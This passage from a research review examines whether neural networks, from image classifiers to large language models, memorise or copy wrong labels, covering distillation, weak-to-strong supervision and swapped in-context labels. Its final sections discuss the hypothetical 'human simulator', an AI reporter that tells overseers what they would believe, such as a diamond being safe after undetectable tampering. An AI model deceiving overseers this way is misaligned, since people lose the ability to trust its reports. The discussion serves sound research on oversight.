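Here the gap is widest at ResNet-32 and ResNet-56 instead of ResNet-20, probably because these networks trained on all the images, while the scores come from networks trained on 70% of them. A smaller training set is easier to fit, so shallower networks can interpolate it. The depth at which average memorisation peaks would then depend on the amount of data, much like the peak in double descent.

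On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues varied the size of MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones. None of them fitted the whole training set, and the average memorisation score rose with every increase in size. Whether a larger network memorises more on average therefore depends on whether the smaller one had already fitted its training data.

### How many images follow each pattern

As the networks grew, more images had scores close to 0 and more had scores close to 1, which the average doesn't show. The same happened when Lukasik and colleagues widened a ResNet-32 instead of adding layers. They then tracked each CIFAR-100 training image across the seven depths and sorted the images by how their scores changed. The table gives their counts for two thresholds. They treated any change in score smaller than the threshold as no change.

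| Change in score with depth | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rising | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falling | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These counts do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models memorise most examples less. Scores fall for only 10–15% of the images. Including images whose scores rise and then fall brings the share to 46% with the lower threshold and 29% with the higher one, still short of a majority. The counts come from the 2023 preprint, but the abstract of the journal version, *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?* (2024), repeats the claim. The claim may be more accurate for networks that already fit all their training data, since the average score falls as they grow further.

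The higher threshold is probably more reliable, because two estimated scores can easily differ by 0.05 by chance for an image that networks get right about half the time when it is left out of training. Raising the threshold also moves many images from "rising, then falling" to "rising", presumably because a small dip after the peak no longer counts.

An example's memorisation score can rise with depth for two reasons. The first is that deeper networks fit labels that shallow ones could not, which accounts for part of the rise because ResNet-8 fits only about two thirds of its training labels. Once a network fits the given label every time, any further rise must come from deeper networks being less likely to predict that label when the image is left out of training.

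### What happens to mislabelled images

To study this second cause, Lukasik and colleagues looked at images that ResNet-20 already fitted, choosing those whose scores changed most between ResNet-20 and ResNet-110. The table shows how often each network gave the recorded label, evidently after training without the image. The scores are calculated as if both networks always predict the recorded label after training on the image.

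| Given label | ResNet-20, left out | ResNet-110, left out | Change in score | ResNet-110's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow tree | 74% | 20% | 0.26 → 0.80 | Forest |
| Telephone | 50% | 9% | 0.50 → 0.91 | Television |
| Pear | 71% | 35% | 0.29 → 0.65 | Sweet pepper |
| Lion | 36% | 94% | 0.64 → 0.06 | Lion |
| Bowl | 34% | 87% | 0.66 → 0.13 | Bowl |

The lion and the bowl are correctly labelled but hard to recognise. ResNet-110 has learned enough from other images to classify them correctly, so it no longer has to memorise them. The images with rising scores are often ambiguous or mislabelled. For example, the willow tree stands among other trees, and ResNet-110 predicts "forest", which is also reasonable.

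Lukasik and colleagues suggest that deeper networks get better at finding the correct label when the recorded one is wrong. A deeper network then has to memorise the recorded label to fit it, even if a shallower one would have predicted that label without memorising it. For ambiguous images, they think small networks tend to predict whichever label is easier to learn, while larger ones shift towards the harder one. The memorisation score would then rise with network size if the annotators chose the easy label and fall if they chose the hard one.

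This affects how to interpret Northcutt and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet classifiers. If larger networks learn more of the annotators' error patterns, they should predict those wrong labels more often on images they have not trained on, and the memorisation scores of those errors should fall with size. For example, a small network that predicts "coyote" in snow has to memorise each "dog" label it fits, while a larger one that has learned the snow rule predicts "dog" anyway. Rising scores on mislabelled images are evidence that larger networks learn fewer of these patterns.

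But the evidence for such a rise is limited. Lukasik and colleagues judged the images by eye, starting from the most extreme cases, and did not count how many of the images with rising scores had wrong labels. These images make up 18–30% of the training set, so many of their labels are probably correct. The researchers suggest that a rising average score in part of a dataset could warn engineers of poor labels there. This could catch scattered errors, but it would miss a labelling mistake that the larger networks had learned as a rule.

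The score takes a lot of compute to calculate, and substitutes that need less can miss these changes. One common substitute is the average probability a network gives the recorded label during training. It correlates well with a quantity closely related to the score, but Lukasik and colleagues found that it does not show the split between low and high scores growing with depth.

### Why distillation reduces memorisation

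Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Engineers use it to get much of a large network's accuracy with less computation. Lukasik and colleagues found that it also reduces memorisation. A ResNet-32 trained on the recorded labels reached 98% accuracy on the training set and 69% on the test set. When it learned from a ResNet-110 instead, its training accuracy fell to 95% and its test accuracy rose to 73%, which narrowed the gap between them from 29 percentage points to 22.

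This can happen even though the teacher trained on the same images and fitted their labels, because its probabilities carry more information than a single label. Suppose a coyote has the wrong label "dog", and the student currently gives "dog" a probability of 20%. Training on the recorded label pushes that probability up with a strength of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the teacher gives "dog" 60% and "coyote" 40%, training on the teacher's probabilities pushes it up with a strength of only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the push stops once the student reaches 60%. For a clear photograph of a dog, the teacher's answer is close to the recorded label, so replacing the label with the teacher's probabilities makes little difference.

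Of the CIFAR-100 images that the ResNet-32 student memorised less when it learned from the ResNet-110, 97.2% had scores that rose across the seven depths, compared with 17.5% of all images. Distillation therefore lowered the scores of at most 18% of the training set. Lukasik and colleagues think that memorising these hard cases less frees the student's capacity for easier ones, which would explain how it can memorise less and still become more accurate. They did not test this explanation separately.

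Less memorisation did not always come with better accuracy. ResNet-20's test accuracy fell from 67% to 64% when it learned from ResNet-110, but rose to 71% when it learned from ResNet-56. A ResNet-32 that learned from another ResNet-32 also memorised less than one trained on the recorded labels, so the teacher does not have to be larger. Since the student's size is fixed in that comparison, the reduction must come from the training method. This supports the view that training matters more than size, at least for errors that a network would otherwise memorise. But if the teacher has learned an error as a rule, the student will learn the same rule from its probabilities.

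### Wrong captions and random labels

Models that learn from captions instead of class labels also memorise wrong descriptions. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) adapted the score to CLIP, which learns similar internal representations for an image and its caption. The adapted score measures how much better a model matches an image with its caption when the pair is in its training set. It also compares the pair with unrelated images and captions, because CLIP learns to make their representations differ from the pair's.

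In one experiment, researchers trained CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and put wrong captions on 500 of the 5,000 pairs whose memorisation they measured. The miscaptioned pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the correctly captioned ones. The wrong captions hardly affected how much CLIP memorised the other pairs, which had an average score of 0.438 when all the captions were correct. Removing badly captioned pairs from training improved the model's performance on new data. The comparison holds the model's size fixed, so it doesn't show whether a larger version would memorise miscaptioned pairs more.

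*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* adds an output that predicts random labels. Without the penalty, this output does not affect the rest of the network, so its accuracy measures how much the network has retained about individual images while learning the ordinary task. On CIFAR-100, wider networks memorised more by this measure, until the accuracy reached 100%.

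The two measures were barely correlated across individual CIFAR-100 images (0.08), although repeated estimates of the random-label measure agreed well with each other. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* explains that Feldman's score largely reflects whether a network could have predicted an image's label from the rest of the dataset. Two nearly identical photographs of an unusual scene would both have low scores, even if the network had stored each of them. A network can therefore retain more about every image as it grows while its average Feldman score falls.

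### Verbatim recall in language models

Studies of memorisation in language models usually measure whether a model can repeat its training text word for word. In the standard test, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and count the passage as memorised if the model continues with exactly the next 50. The passage need not contain a mistake, and the test does not subtract the chance that a model could complete it without having trained on it.

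Larger models recall more of their training text. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the same million passages. The largest model recalled 93% to 95% of the passages that the smallest recalled, and many others. The share of passages recalled grew in proportion to model size raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the kind of text. At those rates, a model 28 times as large recalls roughly 4 to 16 times as many passages.

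This result need not conflict with the falling scores of some CIFAR-100 images, because the two measure different things. Verbatim recall resembles only the first half of the memorisation score, the model's performance on examples it trained on. For image classifiers, that half also improves with size. The score falls when performance on left-out examples improves faster, and the recall test does not measure performance on left-out examples. When estimating growth rates, the researchers excluded passages that a model could already complete before the extra training. They apparently did not exclude them from the overlap comparison, so passages that both models could already complete may have raised the overlap.

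*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) comes closer to Feldman's definition by estimating the effect of training on a piece of text. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, this effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The trends were regular enough to predict memorisation in large models from small ones.

Distillation reduces verbatim recall as well. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text and used it to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter one. For comparison, they trained a second 1.4-billion-parameter model directly on the text. They repeated the experiment with two other model families.

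| Model family | Small model, distilled | Small model, trained on the text | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

In the Pythia family, the teacher recalled 1,955 passages word for word that the directly trained small model did not. The distilled model recalled only 18 of these, and it predicted new text slightly better than the directly trained model. Learning from text the teacher had written, instead of from its probabilities, passed on 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. This fits the explanation that probabilities reduce memorisation because they contain more than one answer.

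These results are still weak evidence about wrong labels, because language models tend to recall the passages that are easiest to learn. In the distillation study, the passages that models memorised most consistently were highly compressible and easy for the model to predict. By contrast, a mislabelled image has a high memorisation score because nothing else in the dataset predicts its label. Neither study planted errors in the training text, so the growth in recall does not show that larger language models memorise more of their annotators' mistakes.

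## Whether large pretrained models copy the errors of a weaker supervisor

Word-for-word recall shows what a language model has stored, but not whether it learns the mistakes in its labels. Researchers can test that by having a small model (the *weak supervisor*) label a dataset, training a larger one (the *strong student*) on those labels, and checking which mistakes reappear on new examples. The supervisor's mistakes are largely systematic because many come from the limits of a small model. Large students repeat many of these mistakes, though apparently fewer than smaller students do. When the wrong labels follow a very simple pattern, such as two classes swapped throughout a prompt, larger models tend to copy them more than smaller models do.

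### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the founding experiment at OpenAI. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Each comparison had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on half of a dataset with its true labels. This supervisor then labelled the other half.
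2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with good labels.

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a side experiment in which AlexNet labelled ImageNet photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a model that had learned from images without labels. It reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true ones, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points, or 58% of the gap, between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels. A student using a stronger version of DINO reached 64.2% and 74.9%, a recovery of only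 42%. This student was more accurate with AlexNet's labels, but it also had a larger gap to recover, so a lower recovery does not mean that a student copied more mistakes.

The main experiments covered language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling. The language tasks were yes-or-no versions of 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and the sentiment of reviews. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

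| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Recovery falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. But training on a much weaker supervisor's labels made some students worse at chess than the same model without fine-tuning. Passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate models helped with chess, but hardly at all with the other tasks.

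### Fewer copied mistakes, but more overfitting

Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test examples. A student that was always right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on 70% of questions. If it agrees on 85%, it must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of questions, which is half of the questions the supervisor got wrong. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had learned some of its errors.

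Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to imitate them. If small size protected a model from systematic errors, one would expect the opposite. However, the measure partly reflects how good the students were to begin with. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when the student and the supervisor both get a question wrong, they count as agreeing. Larger models get fewer questions wrong, so their agreement would be lower even if no student had copied anything.

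Another finding seems to conflict with the previous one. The student's accuracy usually rose throughout training when its capability was close to the supervisor's, but when the two were far apart, it often rose and then fell well before the student had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, compared with about 5 points more for reward modelling.

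The student had not yet seen any example twice, so this decline probably comes from learned error rather than memorised labels. It is also hard to prevent, because without true labels an engineer could only choose the stopping point by the supervisor's own labels on held-out examples, which contain the same errors, as in the example of the coyotes in snow. On the language tasks, choosing it this way recovered 10 points less than choosing it by the true labels.

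The two findings are compatible because one is about students of different sizes and the other is about a single student over the course of training. Suppose a small student repeats 80% of the supervisor's mistakes throughout training, while a large one repeats 50% halfway through and 65% at the end. The large student has overfitted to the supervisor, yet it repeats fewer mistakes than the small one.

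A model that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may still contain more accurate information than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a simple classifier to read the answer from a large model's internal activity. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity. Similarly, small transformers trained on wrong sums still computed the right ones in their earlier layers.

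### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

Burns and colleagues suspected that these results depended on the kind of mistakes small language models make. In an appendix, they varied the errors while keeping the error rate the same.

One experiment trained a student on a supervisor's answers to science questions. Both were simple classifiers that read features from a language model's internal activity. The student could use every feature and the supervisor only some, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. It copied most of the supervisor's mistakes and was hardly more accurate. When the researchers instead trained the student on true labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

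A further experiment combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's before the flips. The student had learned the supervisor's systematic errors without memorising the random ones.

In another test, language models were fine-tuned on true labels, except that the labels were flipped for a chosen set of questions, such as the longest ones or a random selection. Results varied widely between sets. The models learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. With random flips, their accuracy often improved throughout training.

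The most extreme test added a sentence stating the supervisor's opinion to every question, which made imitation trivial. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. They had evidently learned to repeat the stated opinion, even though they could have answered many of the questions correctly.

### Training a student to trust itself

The most effective remedy that Burns and colleagues found is a change to the training target, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss. Instead of the supervisor's probability of "yes", the student learns from a mixture:

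target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

The weight α on the student's own rounded prediction grows during the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 10% and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 10%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 77.5%, so the student barely moves. Liu and colleagues' regulariser for noisy labels similarly holds a network close to its earlier predictions.

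With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, presumably because it only helps if the student's own answers are better than the supervisor's. It also usually failed when the prompt contained the supervisor's opinion, with an average recovery of about 5%.

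Limiting what the student could learn was much less successful. In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues saw no significant improvement from dropout, a stronger penalty on large weights, or a method that restricts fine-tuning to small changes in each layer. Kim and colleagues, however, had found restricted fine-tuning generally more robust to noisy labels. The results probably differ because a supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, so a student does not need much capacity to learn them.

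### Which errors a student inherits

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this more precise for a linear student model that learns from a supervisor's numerical predictions by gradient descent. It splits the input into directions, meaning independent combinations of features, some of which the student learns much faster than others. The student inherits the supervisor's error in full in the directions it has learned, and much less of it in the others.

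A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose that in one direction the correct weight is *a*, the supervisor's weight is off by *e*, and the student has learned a share *f* of the supervisor's weight. If *e* is as likely to be positive as negative, the student's expected squared error in that direction is

(1 − *f*)²*a*² + *f*²*e*².

A student that has learned the direction completely (*f* = 1) inherits all of the supervisor's error, *e*². With *f* = 0.1, it inherits only 1% of that error but misses most of the correct signal in that direction, which adds error unless *a* is zero. Wu and colleagues assume that the correct answer depends on only a few directions, so the student can learn those and avoid most of the supervisor's noise. Under this assumption, they prove that the student outperforms its supervisor once it has enough examples. They also show that stopping at the right time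 matters, because each further direction the student learns adds more of the supervisor's error.

These guarantees require a supervisor that could represent the correct answer and misses it only because its training data were limited. They do not cover a supervisor that cannot represent some feature. In the version of the coyote example where the animals in snow really are huskies, a supervisor that cannot detect snow would label them all "coyote", and a student that can detect snow would still learn to ignore it. Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting error persists however many examples the supervisor labels.

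Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, draw a practical conclusion from the same idea. What matters about a supervisor is the part of its error that a given student inherits, and this can differ greatly between supervisors of equal accuracy. In their simplest case, the student learns everything it can represent and nothing else, so

student's error = *A* + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent,

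where *A* is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The invented figures below are squared errors, with *A* = 0.5.

| Supervisor | Its own error | Part the student can represent | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

Supervisor Z is the most accurate, but X produces the best student. The students of X and Y do better than their supervisors, while Z's student does worse than Z. Li and Cai show that engineers cannot in general find the best supervisor from even an unlimited amount of unlabelled data. They need some checked labels, and the number depends more on how many supervisors they are comparing than on how many features the student has.

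The formula also explains why a larger student can be better or worse than a smaller one. Giving the student one more direction removes *a*² from *A*, because the student can now represent that part of the correct answer, but adds *e*² to the inherited error. The extra capacity helps if *a*² is greater than *e*², meaning the supervisor's labels contain more truth than error in that direction. This matches the earlier conclusion that capacity helps when most of the fine patterns in a dataset are true. The formula is only a rough guide to fine-tuned language models, because they are not linear.

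### When more supervision does harm

A student that inherits more error as it learns more directions could get worse with a larger labelled dataset. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this can happen in linear regression, even when the student and supervisor have the same capacity. The student beats the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels, because it learns too little from fewer and reproduces the supervisor's errors with more.

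They also analyse students with more features than their supervisors. If labels are scarcer than features, too many labels again remove the student's advantage. If features are scarcer, more labels help, but the student must exceed a certain width to beat its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding examples labelled by a weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

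In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Song and Yun (2025) studied a student that learns its own features using a two-layer convolutional network. Some inputs contain an easy feature, some a hard one and some both. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy features, so it has to guess when an input has none. In their simulation, 30% of inputs had only hard features, which limits the supervisor to about 85% accuracy.

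The student can learn the hard features from inputs that contain both kinds, because the supervisor labels these correctly. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student at some point early in training gives the true label to every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong. They could not prove what happens afterwards, but in their simulation with 20,000 examples, accuracy on new inputs came close to 100% and then fell as training continued. They suggest that correct labels lose their influence on training once the student fits them, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues gave for random errors.

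With less data, the student did not need to stop early. It fitted all 2,000 of the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and still beat the supervisor. With only 75 examples, it did no better than the supervisor. Oh et al. found a similar pattern with pairs of MNIST digits, some of which they had made so dark that they were hard to read.

| Training examples for the student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
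|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The student's advantage grows and then shrinks, as the theory suggests, but the evidence is weak. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the student's accuracy typically varied by 1 to 4 points between runs.

### Supervisors that make different mistakes

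Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with openly available language models. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained them on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks with the confidence loss. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
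|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

By these averages, the students recovered 46% of the gap. Goel and colleagues also provide a better measure of copying than overall agreement. They looked at test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same student model got right when trained on true labels. Students trained by the supervisor answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they repeated about 28% of the mistakes they could have avoided, even with a training method designed to prevent this.

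The students also learned something new from the supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, the supervised students were right 42.2% of the time. The ceiling in Burns and colleagues' measure is therefore not a true upper limit, since a supervisor can correctly answer questions that its student would get wrong.

This led Goel and colleagues to ask whether students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves. They measured how often two models give the same answers, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

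similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Students gained much less on tasks where they were similar to the supervisor (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this came from differences in accuracy between supervisor and student, and controlling for those weakened the correlation to −0.35. The result fits Li and Cai's argument that accuracy alone does not determine a supervisor's value, but it does not show that similarity causes the smaller gains, because nobody has yet made a supervisor less similar to its student without also changing what it can do.

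A student is unlikely to correct mistakes it shares with its supervisor. If this similarity does limit what students gain, the problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### Wrong labels in a prompt

A language model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In this setting, larger models have often been more likely to copy wrong labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class and swapped a growing share of the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They then scored the models' answers to new questions against the true labels.

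Small models mostly ignored the swapped labels, and their accuracy stayed close to its usual level or fell towards chance. One of OpenAI's larger models at the time, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was swapped. A model that followed the swapped labels perfectly would have scored about 10%, so text-davinci-002 was mostly following them. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at overriding what they learned in pretraining.

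Size was not the only factor in whether models followed wrong labels. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, and it was trained differently. Google's PaLM models are a fairer comparison because they differ only in size, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%. But extra training on written instructions made PaLM models less likely to follow wrong labels, and the accuracy of the models with this training never fell clearly below guessing at any size.

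*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation. Smaller models concentrate on the most important features, while larger ones use more of them and are therefore more sensitive to noise. Huang and colleagues later found that narrow models keep only the most useful features, which is consistent with this explanation.

More recent tests have used small, openly available models, and their results are mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows some results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

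| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Long film reviews | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |

On the film reviews, the model's accuracy ended up close to chance, so the swapped labels made it less accurate but did not teach it the opposite rule. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn such a rule from a prompt. One measure behind this conclusion would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible. The accuracies are better evidence, but they come from prompts with at most eight examples, compared with 32 in Jerry Wei and colleagues' two-class tasks. Accuracy on film reviews fell as the number of swapped examples grew from one to eight, so more examples might have pushed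 it well below 50%.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned swapped labels on some tasks. Learning them therefore does not strictly require a larger model, at least for certain kinds of question. No published tests of this kind seem to cover the largest models of 2026.

Following swapped labels is also not clearly a mistake, because a user whose examples all call good reviews "negative" may want the model to do the same. Burns and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which the prompt contained five examples labelled by a weak supervisor and only some of the labels were wrong. The largest students did about as well with these prompts as after ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, and sometimes better, but they did better still with true labels.

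### Why the effect of size differs

These experiments differ from those on image classifiers in what the models had already learned, how much flawed data they were given and how simple the errors were. These differences may explain the apparent conflict with the image classifier results, in which larger networks repeated annotators' mistakes slightly more often.

| Experiment | Earlier knowledge of the task | Flawed labels | Errors | Larger models copy |
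|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, ImageNet | None | 1.3 million images, many passes | Annotators' habits | Slightly more |
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | Extensive pretraining | Small datasets, at most two passes | A smaller model's mistakes | Less |
| Jerry Wei and colleagues, prompts | Extensive pretraining | 32 examples for two classes | Two classes swapped | More |

Pretraining gives a model a source of correct answers other than the labels. An ImageNet classifier trained from scratch can learn what a coyote is only from the annotators' labels, while a pretrained language model may only need the labels to identify which question it should answer. Burns and colleagues found some support for this in reward modelling, where the student recovered 10 to 20 points more of the gap when they first trained it on the text of the conversations without ratings. Kisel and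 colleagues' comparison of image models is also consistent with this, since the models that relied most on ImageNet's labels did worst on mislabelled images relative to their usual rank.

Pretraining may also make these experiments look too favourable. Burns and colleagues point out that their models' pretraining text probably included questions much like the test questions, along with correct answers. This cannot explain the result with DINO, which had never seen a label. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models will have learned a great deal about human judgement, so they may imitate people more easily than these students imitated small models.

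The amount of flawed data determines how far its labels can override what the model learned in pretraining. With unlimited data and ordinary training, a student with enough capacity would reproduce its supervisor exactly and perform no better. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments stopped far short of this, but the most capable ones began to overfit before the end of the first pass through the data. ImageNet classifiers are commonly trained on each label about 90 times, so they have much more opportunity to learn the annotators' habits.

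Prompts may give the opposite result to fine-tuning because the error in them is simpler. A small model's mistakes depend on many details of what it failed to learn, and a larger model has no simple way to represent them. Swapping two labels is a single rule that fits every example, and larger models are better at finding such rules from a few examples. In the coyote example, a large pretrained model that already recognises coyotes might ignore a few scattered wrong labels but readily learn the snow rule if annotators applied it consistently.

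## Whether large language models learn the errors of human annotators

A large language model may learn mistakes in human labels more easily than mistakes in labels from a weaker model. Human mistakes tend to follow habits, and a language model is trained on a great deal of text by people who have those habits. A capable model might therefore fit human labels best by predicting what the annotator will say, even when the annotator is wrong. Researchers have found patterns in human judgements that a model could learn, and have found chatbots that behave as if they had learned them. But few of these studies varied model size, and much of the behaviour has other possible causes.

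### The human-simulator argument

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what a plan would lead to and what the vault's camera would show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by labelling cases they can judge from the video.

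Two different reporters could fit those labels. A "direct translator" turns what the predictor has computed into an answer. A "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that nobody could tell, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator that it is safe.

Both reporters fit the training data equally well when every label is correct, but the human simulator fits better when people make predictable mistakes, because it predicts the wrong labels too. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that all the errors fall on one recognisable kind of question. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 95% on every question has a cross-entropy of h(0.05) = 0.29 bits per label, while a model that also predicts the errors has a cross-entropy of zero.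 Over 10,000 labels the difference is about 2,900 bits, so the simulator is the shorter explanation of the data if describing the annotator takes less than 2,900 bits more than describing the truth. With a million labels, the threshold rises to about 290,000 bits. Gradient descent does not actually search for the shortest explanation, but the calculation shows why more data of the same quality does not help the translator.

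Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings must include those errors, whatever kind of system makes the prediction. If so, a model that fits the ratings well will repeat any mistake that most raters make. He also claims that a system which maximises human ratings will favour the cases where people overrate it. This second claim is about optimisation, and it could also be true of a reward that was not learned from labels.

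Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about labelling errors. They suggest penalising the reporter only for answers that people are confident are wrong, training a second model to point out reasons for doubt, and re-checking the few labels that most affect the result. But they are confident only that training could tolerate a very low error rate. If the honest reporter needed 10,000 labels, they would be comfortable with a rate well below one in 10,000, so the dataset would probably contain no errors. They worry most that training might produce the human simulator even without labelling errors.

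### Why the truth may be easier to learn

A human simulator has to model how people reason, while a direct translator only has to find the relevant facts among those the predictor already represents. If training favours simple solutions, it may therefore favour the translator. Something similar could be true of a pretrained language model that already represents the correct answers. This would fit Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. However, students of every size recovered little of the performance gap in reward modelling, where the labels recorded people's preferences.

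Size could also work against the translator. Christiano and colleagues note that a model of human reasoning need not grow when the predictor does, whereas translation may become more complicated. They imagine a predictor that represents the world as low-level physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. The translation gets longer with each layer between the physics and the idea of a person, until simulating a human is simpler. They admit that the example is not very realistic. A second difficulty, which seems more relevant to language models, is that a predictor that is good at anticipating people already contains a model of them, which the reporter could reuse with little added complexity.

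Larger models probably represent both the truth and the annotator's judgements better than small ones do, but that alone does not show which they will learn first in training.

### Habits of individual annotators

There is good evidence that models pick up the habits of particular annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, fine-tuned BERT on three datasets of language questions written by crowd workers, with and without a code identifying who wrote each example.

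| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |

Giving the model the worker's identity improved its performance, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could often identify the most productive workers from their writing alone, especially on CommonsenseQA.

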